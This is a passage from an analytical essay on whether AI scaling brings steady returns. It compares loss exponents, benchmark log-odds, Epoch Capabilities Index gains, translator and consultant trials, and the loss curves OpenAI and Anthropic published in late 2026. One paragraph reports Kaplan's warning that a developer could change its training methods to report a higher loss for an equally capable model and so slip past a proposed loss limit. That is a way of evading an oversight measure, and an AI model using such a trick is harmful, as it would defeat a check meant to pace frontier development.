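| Errors fall like reducible loss, k = 0.6 | 0.26 | 1.8 times | 15 times | 1.8 years |
| METR, seven-month doubling | 0.8 | 6 times | 2.4 times | 7 months |
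| METR, four-month doubling | 1.4 | 24 times | 1.7 times | 4 months |

Even the most generous calculation from the loss gives a doubling time for task length about three times as long as METR's original trend. Only an enormous measurement error could close that gap, so either the model errors that matter on long tasks fall much faster than the average loss, or something other than training compute drives much of the growth in task length.

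Task errors could easily fall faster without a visible change in the loss. Suppose that one token in a thousand decides whether a step succeeds, and that a model gives the right choice a probability of 99% each time. Those tokens contribute 0.00001 nats to the average loss. To match METR's original trend, assuming a constant failure rate, a tenfold increase in compute would have to remove 84% of the errors on those tokens. That would lower the average loss by less than 0.00001 nats, which is too little to see on any scaling curve. The loss therefore can't show whether task errors are falling this fast.

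The other explanation has better evidence. Without written-out reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps of Sinha and colleagues' adding task, while R1, its thinking version, completed over 100. The two share the same pretraining, so this gain of at least 25 times came from post-training and from the extra computation R1 does when it answers. METR also gives models tools and lets them work through many steps, so they can run a program, see that it fails and repair it, but the formula does not account for repairs.

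Better algorithms also account for part of the increase in task length. If they cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, as in the estimates Ord cites, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. The exponent for a seven-month doubling in task length then drops from 0.8 to 0.46, and a tenfold increase in effective compute makes tasks 2.9 times as long. AI may itself be speeding up this kind of progress. According to Newsroom America, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the speedup at Anthropic at a factor of about two, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

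The 0.8 figure includes the effects of everything that improved alongside pretraining compute, so using it in place of 0.05 wrongly attributes those effects to compute. To isolate the effect of compute, researchers would have to train models that differ only in pretraining compute, give them the same post-training and tools, and measure how long a task each can finish. The comparison of Qwen3 and Gemma3 models comes closest, but it covers only seven models and one very simple task.

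## Checking the exponent against measured performance on tasks

Researchers have run many experiments that isolate the effect of compute on short tasks, such as exam questions and small programming problems, but few on long tasks. The short-task results are a fairly direct check on the steady-returns reading, though using them requires deciding when two gains in performance count as equal.

### Steady gains in log-odds

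Percentage points are a poor unit for this because they run out. A model that scores 95% can't gain another 20 points, however much it improves. Many researchers therefore use the odds of success, p/(1 − p), where p is the share of questions a model gets right. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, has no upper or lower limit. In these terms the steady-returns reading is a straight line:

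ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + s · log₁₀ C

Here C is training compute, and a and s are constants for a given test. Each tenfold increase in compute adds s to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by a constant factor, e^s. If measurements show that later tenfold increases multiply the odds by less than earlier ones did, the formula doesn't fit and returns on that test are shrinking.

Suppose that each tenfold triples the odds (s = 1.1) and that a model starts with a score of 10%.

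| Tenfolds of compute | Odds of success | Accuracy | Points gained | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | | |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% | 15 | 17% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 25 | 33% |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25 | 50% |
| 4 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 15 | 60% |
| 5 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% | 6.4 | 64% |
| 6 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% | 2.4 | 66% |
| 7 | 243 to 1 | 99.6% | 0.8 | 66% |

In percentage points, progress looks slow, then fast, then slow again. The tenfold increase in compute just before the table begins would have raised the score by only 6.4 points, from 3.6% to 10%. Someone who saw only the last three rows might conclude that scaling had almost stopped working, although each tenfold increase there removes about two thirds of the remaining errors. When scores are near 100%, the straight line in log-odds is approximately a power law for the error rate, with an exponent of log₁₀ 3, or 0.48,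 almost ten times the exponent for the loss.

Amodei's made-up coding scores of 20%, 40% and 60% rise by equal steps in percentage points, but their odds grow by a factor of 2.7 and then 2.25. A straight line in log-odds through the first two scores would put the third at 64%, which nobody could distinguish from 60% using real scores from a handful of models. The difference becomes clear only later. Equal steps in points would reach 100% after two more tenfold increases in scale, while the log-odds line would reach 83% and then 93%.

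### Training runs that differ only in compute

The cleanest test is to train a series of models in the same way and change only the compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this at Apple in 130 runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion training tokens. They kept the design of the network and the mixture of web text, code and mathematics the same, and tested the models on twelve well-known benchmarks. When the number of tokens per parameter was fixed at 20, the scores followed

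−ln Q = A / C^α

where A and α are constants for each benchmark. Q is the accuracy with the effect of guessing taken out. On a test with four options, for example, guessing gives 25%, so a score of 40% counts as 15 points out of a possible 75, or 20%. The equation has the same form as the 2020 law, with −ln Q in place of the loss. It has no floor because, apart from faulty questions, nothing prevents a perfect score.

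This curve is also S-shaped, but it isn't quite a straight line in log-odds. If α = 0.3, a value chosen for easy arithmetic, each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q, so Q rises to its square root. A score of 10% then rises to 32%, 56%, 75%, 87% and 93%. The odds grow by a factor of 4.2 at first, then by 2.8 and 2.3, and the factor settles near 2. Measured by growth in the odds, returns therefore diminish while scores are low and become steady once they are high.

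To test the equation, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of larger runs. The errors averaged 2.0 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on a set of school mathematics problems. They also tried the more common method of predicting the loss from compute and then the score from the loss. Its errors were about three times as large, apparently because mistakes in the first step carry over into the second. It may therefore be better to estimate the effect of compute on performance directly, without using the loss.

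The largest run used only 6.7 times the compute of the largest one in the fit. OpenAI extrapolated much further for GPT-4. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI predicted the model's results on a set of programming problems from runs with a thousandth of the compute. As models grew, average performance improved smoothly, although success on individual problems sometimes fell.

Other researchers have found far less regularity. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked whether scores improved predictably as the loss fell on 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. After a simple transformation of the loss, the improvement followed a straight line on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores jumped suddenly, moved erratically, showed no trend or got worse.

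Small changes in the set-up could also change the trend. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and three of them showed noticeably different trends there. Scores on a test of common sense rose cleanly with falling loss in one study, but rose and fell in the other, which offered fewer answer options. A set of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. On one reading test, which of two training sets seemed to produce the better models depended on whether the loss was measured on web text or computer code.

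The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles do. Lourie and colleagues counted a sudden jump as a failure because it is hard to extrapolate, but a steady gain in log-odds can look like a jump when plotted as a percentage. Krajewski and colleagues avoided several sources of noise by using a single training recipe, leaving out the loss, and excluding from their fits any scores within five points of guessing. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on the same data have the same level of capability at a given loss, even if their architectures and tokenizers differ. This result, described in *Small-Scale Experiments*, helps reconcile the two papers.

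Some tasks still show no visible trend, and twelve popular benchmarks can't represent every task. Krajewski and colleagues found the same problem when they repeated their experiment with C4, a plain collection of web text. Scores on code and mathematics stayed at the level of guessing as budgets rose from 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly four tenfold increases. Extra compute barely improved those scores until the training data included code and mathematics. The gain from a tenfold increase in compute therefore depends on the whole training recipe. All of these results are for models before post-training, which can change the scores a great deal.

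### How the choice of metric bends the curve

On some tasks, scores stay near zero as models grow and then rise suddenly. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and each tenfold increase in compute quadruples the odds of getting a digit right. Over three such increases, accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 80%, then 94%, then 98.5%. If the digits are independent and only a fully correct answer earns credit, the score rises from 0.1% to 11%, then 55%, then 86%.

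The gain is constant for single digits, but the odds of getting a whole answer right grow by a factor of about 120, then 10, then 5. The same results could therefore support a claim of steady returns or of sharply diminishing returns, depending on whether success means a correct digit or a correct answer. A customer who needs the whole number would use the score for whole answers.

The format of the questions also affects how closely performance tracks scale. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, tested models on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions from many subjects. Scale explained 28% of the variation in the models' loss on the answers when they had to choose a letter, and 61% when the researchers instead used the probability of the letter together with the full text of the option. The best accuracy hardly changed. The researchers think such choices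 cause much of the irregularity in earlier studies. But Lourie and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent" even with a better metric.

### Gains per tenfold in different subjects

A single exponent for all text is an average over subjects that improve at different rates. Held and colleagues measured these differences with 255 models, trained on three datasets with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP. For each compute budget, they chose the best balance between model size and the amount of training text.

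On one of the datasets, a mixture of web pages and machine-written rephrasings, a hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss on MMLU's science and technology questions from 2.45 to 1.56. On humanities questions, the loss fell from 3.16 to 1.61. Each tenfold increase therefore cut the loss by an average of 20% in science and 29% in the humanities. If no floor is subtracted from the loss, the exponents are 0.098 and 0.146. At those rates, halving the loss would take about 1,200 times the compute in science and about 110 times in the humanities.

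In this case the weaker subject caught up, and the gaps between subjects also narrowed on the other two datasets. Varieties of English didn't follow the same pattern. With each tenfold increase in scale, the loss on Canadian English improved by 0.3% to 0.5% more than the loss on American English. Sri Lankan English fell behind American English by 0.5% to 0.9% per tenfold increase and Nigerian English by 0.3% to 0.8%, although the models got better at all of them. Across ten varieties, the models improved more with scale on those with more English speakers online, probably because these varieties make up more of the training text. That fits the C4 result for code and mathematics.

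The models in the study are small, trained with at most about 1/200,000 of the compute that Ord gives for GPT-4, so the gaps may close, persist or reverse at larger scales. The study also measures loss by subject, and Held and colleagues note that nobody has established how a lower loss on a regional variety of English affects a model's usefulness to the people who speak it.

### Comparing released models

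Training hundreds of models is expensive, so some researchers study published models instead. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses results for 77 models from 21 families. Models in a family such as Meta's Llama 2 share a training recipe, so comparing them removes most of the effect of better data and algorithms.

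"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" reduces each model's scores on about eight standard benchmarks to a few underlying quantities. One of these, close to a weighted average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Within each model family, it rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9 (1 would be a perfect line). Families differed in how much of this general ability they got from the same amount of compute.

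Ruan and colleagues then used this ability measure to predict the log-odds of success on other tasks, including four that earlier researchers had described as emerging suddenly. When they plotted many models together, the results formed smooth S-shaped curves instead of jumps. For most of these tests, they fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and used them to predict the results of 30 stronger ones. The predictions were good, and much better than predictions from training compute alone, because the same compute produces more ability in some model families than in others. In May 2024, they also published predictions for models that did not exist yet, which were also accurate for models released by September, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

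This is good evidence that performance on different tasks moves together and that jumps are often smooth when examined closely, but weaker evidence that each tenfold increase in compute brings an equal gain. Most families contain only three to five models, and an R² above 0.9 is easy to reach with so few. If scores across four models, evenly spaced in log compute, rose by 3, then 2, then 1 points, a straight line would still fit with an R² of 0.95, even though the last gain was a third of the first. The general ability measure is also built from percentages, so its straight line has to bend before the scores reach 100%.

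A bigger problem with plots that mix model families, and with METR's trend, is that some of the improvement that appears to come from compute comes from better methods. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, notes that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 outperform older ones trained with the same amount of compute. The trends also leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because their developers have not disclosed enough to estimate their training compute.

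A LessWrong analysis, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, estimates that the compute needed for a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. Its estimates for individual performance levels range from a factor of 2 to about 30,000, and a commenter took this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. Some of the fall comes from training small models on the output of larger ones. Even at a factor of 16, a year of new methods could raise a score more than a tenfold increase in compute would.

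### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models as the models improve. A test that separated the models of 2021 may be too easy for every current model, and a test that challenges current models would have given all the old ones a score of zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind combined many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

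The method borrows from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The expected score depends on all three:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α_b · (C_m − D_b)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark make it possible to place the two on the same scale. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI now uses a version that also estimates the uncertainty of each value, and it fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation doesn't use compute or release dates, so a relation between ECI and compute would be a finding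 about the models.

Each extra ECI point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant factor, but the factor differs between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21. With both at a difficulty of about 145, an increase in ECI from 140 to 150 raises a model's success rate from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The odds grow 2.2-fold on WeirdML and 8.2-fold on ARC-AGI.

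According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a rise from 100 to 110 on the index should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, though other things that people care about don't necessarily rise in proportion. The formula behind the index assumes that every benchmark turns capability into scores through the same S-shaped curve. A different curve would keep the models in roughly the same order but change the distances between them. Equal steps on the index are therefore equal steps in log-odds on tests, but they may not have equal value.

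### ECI points per tenfold

Ho and colleagues related capability to compute to separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. They used three Llama families with four models each. On their original scale, capability rose by an average of 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of e, or 0.39 units for each tenfold increase. GPT-5 is 0.84 units above the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.68 above the October version. If the gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet corresponds to 20 ECI points, a tenfold increase in compute is worth about 9 points using the June version or 11 using the October version. By the same study's conversion, that gain would make a model's time horizon about four times as long.

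A ten-point step would roughly double the odds of success on WeirdML and multiply them by eight on ARC-AGI. Getting from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points on WeirdML, which would require three and a half tenfold increases in compute, and about 13 points on ARC-AGI, which would require little more than one. These gains look nothing like the 11% fall in loss that the same increase in compute produces.

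The estimate is uncertain. The slope for Llama 3.1, the newest family, is 0.12, compared with 0.18 and 0.20 for the older two. Across the families, a tenfold increase in compute adds between 7 and 14 points. The lower slope for the newest models might mean that returns are diminishing, but Ho and colleagues could not explain it and are suspicious of it. Llama 2's models range from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters and share the same training data, so the family covers only about one tenfold increase in compute, which is too narrow a range to show whether the next tenfold increase would add as much.

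GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, so it offers a rough check at a larger scale. It scores 0.49 units higher than the original GPT-4, slightly more than the 0.39 that the Llama slope predicts. But the two models are nearly two years apart, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone add about 0.3 units a year. Compute and algorithms together should have added nearly twice what GPT-4.5 gained. This supports Ord's impression that the model was a disappointment, but only weakly, because the estimate for algorithms includes gains from the switch to reasoning models, and GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model.

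That switch shows how much post-training can distort a comparison over time. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, but by only 6 points a year among models without reasoning.

The index also has the weaknesses of its benchmarks. A nearly saturated test measures a model's ability imprecisely. In a toy model in the LessWrong post *a benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on a very hard mathematics test fixes a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% leaves an uncertainty of 4 points. Developers can also tune models to popular tests. Finally, a single number can't show what each model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

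High scores also don't guarantee that a model can do a job. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models some of its staff's work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

### Trials with professionals

Randomized trials come closest to measuring what people pay for. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports a trial in which 300 professional translators were given 1,800 tasks, with help from one of 13 language models or from none. A tenfold increase in a model's training compute raised the translators' speed by 12.3%, their grades by 0.18 standard deviations and their earnings per minute by 16.1%. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

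A gain of 12.3% per tenfold increase in compute means that speed grows as compute to the power of 0.05. This matches the exponent for the loss almost exactly, but probably by coincidence, since a second trial found a lower exponent. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers for tasks such as revising a financial report or analysing a test of two web pages. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if an expert graded it highly. In this trial, a tenfold increase in compute cut the time per task by 6.3%, an exponent of 0.028.

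At that rate, a 20-minute task would take 18.7 minutes after one tenfold increase in compute and 14.4 minutes after five such increases. Halving the time would require about 45 billion times as much compute. Of the performance measurements here, this one best supports the reading that returns are poor, and it concerns paid work rather than an abstract score.

Some of the 6.3% may not come from compute. Merali assigned people to models at random, so differences between the groups show which models helped more. They don't show how much of that help came from compute, because the models with more compute also tended to be newer. Merali attributes 56% of the improvement over successive releases to compute and 44% to better algorithms, but that split is based on only 13 models.

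Using any model raised base earnings per minute by 81%, far more than a tenfold increase in training compute did. But the trial probably understates what better models can do, because participants could use them only through a plain chat window with limited access to tools. AI raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing, but by only $0.34 on tasks that needed several steps in other software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The trial did not test agents that operate such software themselves.

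The way people used the models also limited the results. The quality of the models' unaided work rose steadily with compute, but professionals produced work of about the same quality whichever model they used. Merali suggests that they stopped once the work seemed good enough. They also still had to read the task, write prompts and check the answers, and a better model does little to shorten those steps. A model that could complete the whole task unaided would save nearly all of a worker's time, but a trial of assisted work can't measure that gain.

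## Checking the exponent against the loss curves of frontier models

The largest controlled experiments used hundreds of times less compute than GPT-4, so they can't show whether the loss still falls as expected at the scale of current products. The companies that train models at that scale know how their losses have changed but rarely publish them. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs within two weeks of each other, as part of a debate about whether companies should limit how low the loss of new models goes until they can better understand and monitor them.

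### OpenAI's curve

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's figures first, on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from the simple process of training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. He thinks tracking progress at such prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI.

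OpenAI measured the loss (log-perplexity) of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5. It tested the pretrained version of each on the same text from its own codebase, which it had held out of training. The losses below appear in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and in a Chinese news article by 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column converts each loss to the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens.

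| Model | Loss | Mean probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

These losses are less than half those in the 2020 and Chinchilla studies, mainly because code is more predictable than web text. The Chinchilla floor of 1.69 nats therefore does not apply here. The floor for OpenAI's code must be below 0.732, since a model has already reached that loss.

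The loss has fallen unevenly. In the commentary *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It began falling again with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's gains from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the switch to reasoning models.

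Pachocki also linked particular abilities to particular losses. According to overfeed.news, he wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that further transformative abilities should appear between about 0.70 and 0.68. The first claim describes something that happened, but that model had also gone through post-training, so its loss alone does not explain the results. The second is a forecast with little evidence to support it. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

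### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, first author on the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls the loss an excellent research tool that can, for example, forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also published Anthropic's losses, which 机器之心 lists in an article. The article dates Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic released the model on 9 November.

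| Claude model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231, 0.225 |

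Claude 3.5 Sonnet's loss of 0.279 can't be meaningfully compared with GPT-4o's 0.904 because each company tests on its own code, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains. The first loss is less than a third of the second, though the two models came out about a month apart and had similar abilities. Using different units can also produce a gap this large, since the loss per character in the 2020 dataset is less than a quarter of the loss per token.

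oaoage reports that only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. Even that is generous, because a change of unit multiplies a slope as well as a height. Percentages avoid this problem. From March 2023 to November 2026, the loss fell by 24% from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2 and by 16% from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra. But the percentages still depend on how much of each company's code is unpredictable, and GPT-4 was a stronger starting point than Claude 1, so they don't show that Anthropic's pretraining improved more.

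### A faster fall in 2026

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR published an analysis of his data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It fits two straight lines to the losses by release date and estimates from the data where they meet. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the unreleased model. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

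At the new pace, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to the top of Pachocki's window in two and a half months and to the bottom in four. That extrapolation relies on less than a year of data, however, and the slower decline before it was uneven. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered the loss by about 0.08 nats, which is more than the total of about 0.07 that a fall of 0.022 a year gives for late 2022 to early 2026. OpenAI's earlier record is therefore closer to one large drop followed by a long plateau than to a steady decline, and 2026 is the second time its loss has dropped quickly.

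Anthropic's loss curve bends less than OpenAI's. Techkoll describes an update in which METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The released models in the table above show a similar pattern. Their loss fell by about 0.018 nats a year from March 2023 to February 2025, and by about 0.025 a year from then to the release of Fable 5.2 in November 2026, or 0.027 using the September release date given by 机器之心. Including the unreleased November model raises the rate since February 2025 to 0.031. These periods don't isolate 2026, but the change in rate between them is far less than sevenfold.

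### Why OpenAI's loss fell so quickly

The most ordinary explanation is that OpenAI released a backlog. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the LessWrong forum, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The commenter thinks OpenAI then trained several larger models in quick succession, using computing power it had built up in the meantime. Outsiders usually estimate that the biggest training runs take three to four months, and a run of that length would fit in the five or six months that gw puts between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra.

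The commenter does not claim to be certain of this, but calls it the hypothesis that others must beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out. It fits the plateau before 2026 and explains why Anthropic, which had no such plateau, shows a weaker bend. If it is right, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is used up, perhaps by about 0.04 nats a year, its average since GPT-4. The unreleased November model, whose loss is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

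Another possibility is that AI systems are now speeding up the research behind pretraining. METR's assessment of Anthropic supports this in general terms, finding that AI help had roughly doubled the company's pace. But a doubling is much less than sevenfold, and if AI help were the main cause, Anthropic's loss curve should have bent about as sharply as OpenAI's. Pachocki seems to expect the largest effect later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. AI help and a backlog could also have worked together, and their effects can't be separated using the loss curve.

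Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. According to Ivanov's summary in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ord objects that companies now emphasize code more when they train their models. A newer model would then do better on a test made of code without having improved as much at predicting text in general. In the C4 experiments, scores on code barely moved until the training data included code, which shows that the data mixture can matter this much.

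Ivanov has some evidence against the objection. He measured the perplexity of open-weight models, which anyone can download, on code, web text and a mixture of other material. All of the text was written after the models' training data ended. The three measures rose and fell together from model to model. This is not conclusive, because the models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and a difference in size that large would make almost any two measures of prediction agree, so the test could easily miss a modest shift towards code at one company.

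Don't Worry About the Vase mentions two more weaknesses of the measurement, although Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an artifact. OpenAI admits that the test set is small, and it may not have corrected for changing its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. Each token then carries more of the text, so the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. On the old tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be 0.859, and part of the plateau after GPT-4 would be steady progress. The drop after GPT-5.2 would still remain, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

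Training methods can also change the loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that a company can change how it reduces the learning rate at the end of pretraining, or add a second training objective, and get a worse loss but an equally good finished model. He was describing how a company might get around a limit, but an innocent change of method could also raise the loss without making the model worse.

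### An illustration in effective compute

None of these curves can confirm or refute an exponent, because an exponent relates loss to compute and the companies plotted loss against time. Raschka wrote that he would love to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Until someone publishes such a chart, one can only assume an exponent and calculate how much effective compute the fall in loss would represent.

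The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of what OpenAI used. It takes the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 and divides the starting loss by the final loss, after subtracting the assumed floor E from both. Raising the result to the power of one over the exponent gives the growth in effective compute:

growth = ((0.91 − E) / (0.76 − E))^(1/exponent)

With an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes (0.91/0.76)²⁰, or about 37, times as much compute. The other rows use the unrounded original Chinchilla exponent, about 0.154, with three assumed floors. The last column repeats the calculation for the next step, from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's window.

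| Exponent | Assumed floor | Growth from 0.91 to 0.76 | Further growth to reach 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none | 37 times | 7 times |
| 0.154 | 0.5 | 19 times | 8 times |
| 0.154 | 0.6 | 74 times | 42 times |
| 0.154 | 0.7 | 3,500 times | out of reach |

The floor matters more than the exponent. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 nearly quadruples the answer, and a floor of 0.7, which the data don't rule out, makes it almost 200 times as large. Pachocki's forecast assumes that the floor is below 0.68. He may well be right, but we can't confirm that without a better model.

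The first three rows look small compared with general trends. If effective compute had grown 13.5-fold a year, as in the estimates for long tasks, it would have increased about 14,000-fold in the 44 months between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra. At that rate, the 2020 law predicts that loss would fall by about 0.11 nats in the year after GPT-4. METR's slow line has a fifth of that slope, and its fast line has about 1.4 times that slope.

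OpenAI's loss has therefore fallen much less since 2023 than simply combining the 2020 exponent with industry-wide growth would imply, even with the rapid progress of 2026. One reason, suggested by gw's comment, is that OpenAI's pretraining didn't keep up with industry trends. Companies also often train smaller models on more text than is best for the loss, because smaller models cost less to run. A high loss floor, or a much lower exponent for code than for web text, would have the same effect. Plotting the loss against compute could begin to separate these explanations.

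### GPT-4.5 as a test of one tenfold

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, comes closest to providing the compute values needed to plot a loss curve. It used about ten times GPT-4's compute and had no reasoning training, so it is a fairly clean example of a single large increase in pretraining.

Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the GPT-4.5 team thought of pretraining as compression and preferred loss and perplexity to task-based benchmarks as its core measures. The article adds that even a small improvement in loss can cause a disproportionately large change in a model's behavior.

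The loss on OpenAI's code fell only 3.7%, from about 0.91 to 0.876 nats. The 2020 law predicts a 10.9% fall for a tenfold increase in compute, which would have taken the loss to 0.811. Even with the Chinchilla exponent and the highest floor that the data permit, 0.732, the loss should have fallen to 0.857. Under the 2020 law, GPT-4.5's improvement was only as large as a doubling of compute should bring, even though it also had the benefit of nearly two years of better algorithms.

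The gap between GPT-4.5 and the 2020 law is the best evidence in the published curves that a very large run can fall short of the scaling laws, but it is weak because it comes from a single model. The figure of ten times is an outside estimate, and the loss was measured on one company's code rather than on the mixture of text GPT-4.5 was trained on. If OpenAI did not correct for its new tokenizer, and the tokenizer splits this code into 7% fewer tokens, the whole gap disappears.

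GPT-4.5 looks better on tests of ability, scoring 137 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. The 10-point gap is close to the 9 to 11 points per tenfold increase in compute implied by Ho and colleagues' comparison of Llama models, though OpenAI has not said how much compute GPT-4o took. GPT-4.5's loss was only 3% lower than GPT-4o's. GPT-4.5 therefore supports part of each reading, since the tenfold increase in compute seems to have lowered the loss by less than the law predicts but still came with about the usual gain in measured ability.

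Press reports of disappointment inside OpenAI are easier to understand given that, within two months, the company had released o3, a reasoning model that scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 with a loss close to GPT-4o's.

### Equal losses and unequal scores

Kaplan's main objection to relying on the loss is that it doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. Techkoll reports that he wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly increased capability, as measured by the ECI among other things, with almost no change in loss. The pairs below use losses and scores from 机器之心, with the scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so each pair compares models from the same company.

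| From | To | Change in loss | Change in AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o1 | none | up 15.5 |
| GPT-4o | o3 | down 0.002 | up 22 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | down 0.028 | up 10 |
| o3 | GPT-4.5 | down 0.026 | down 12 |
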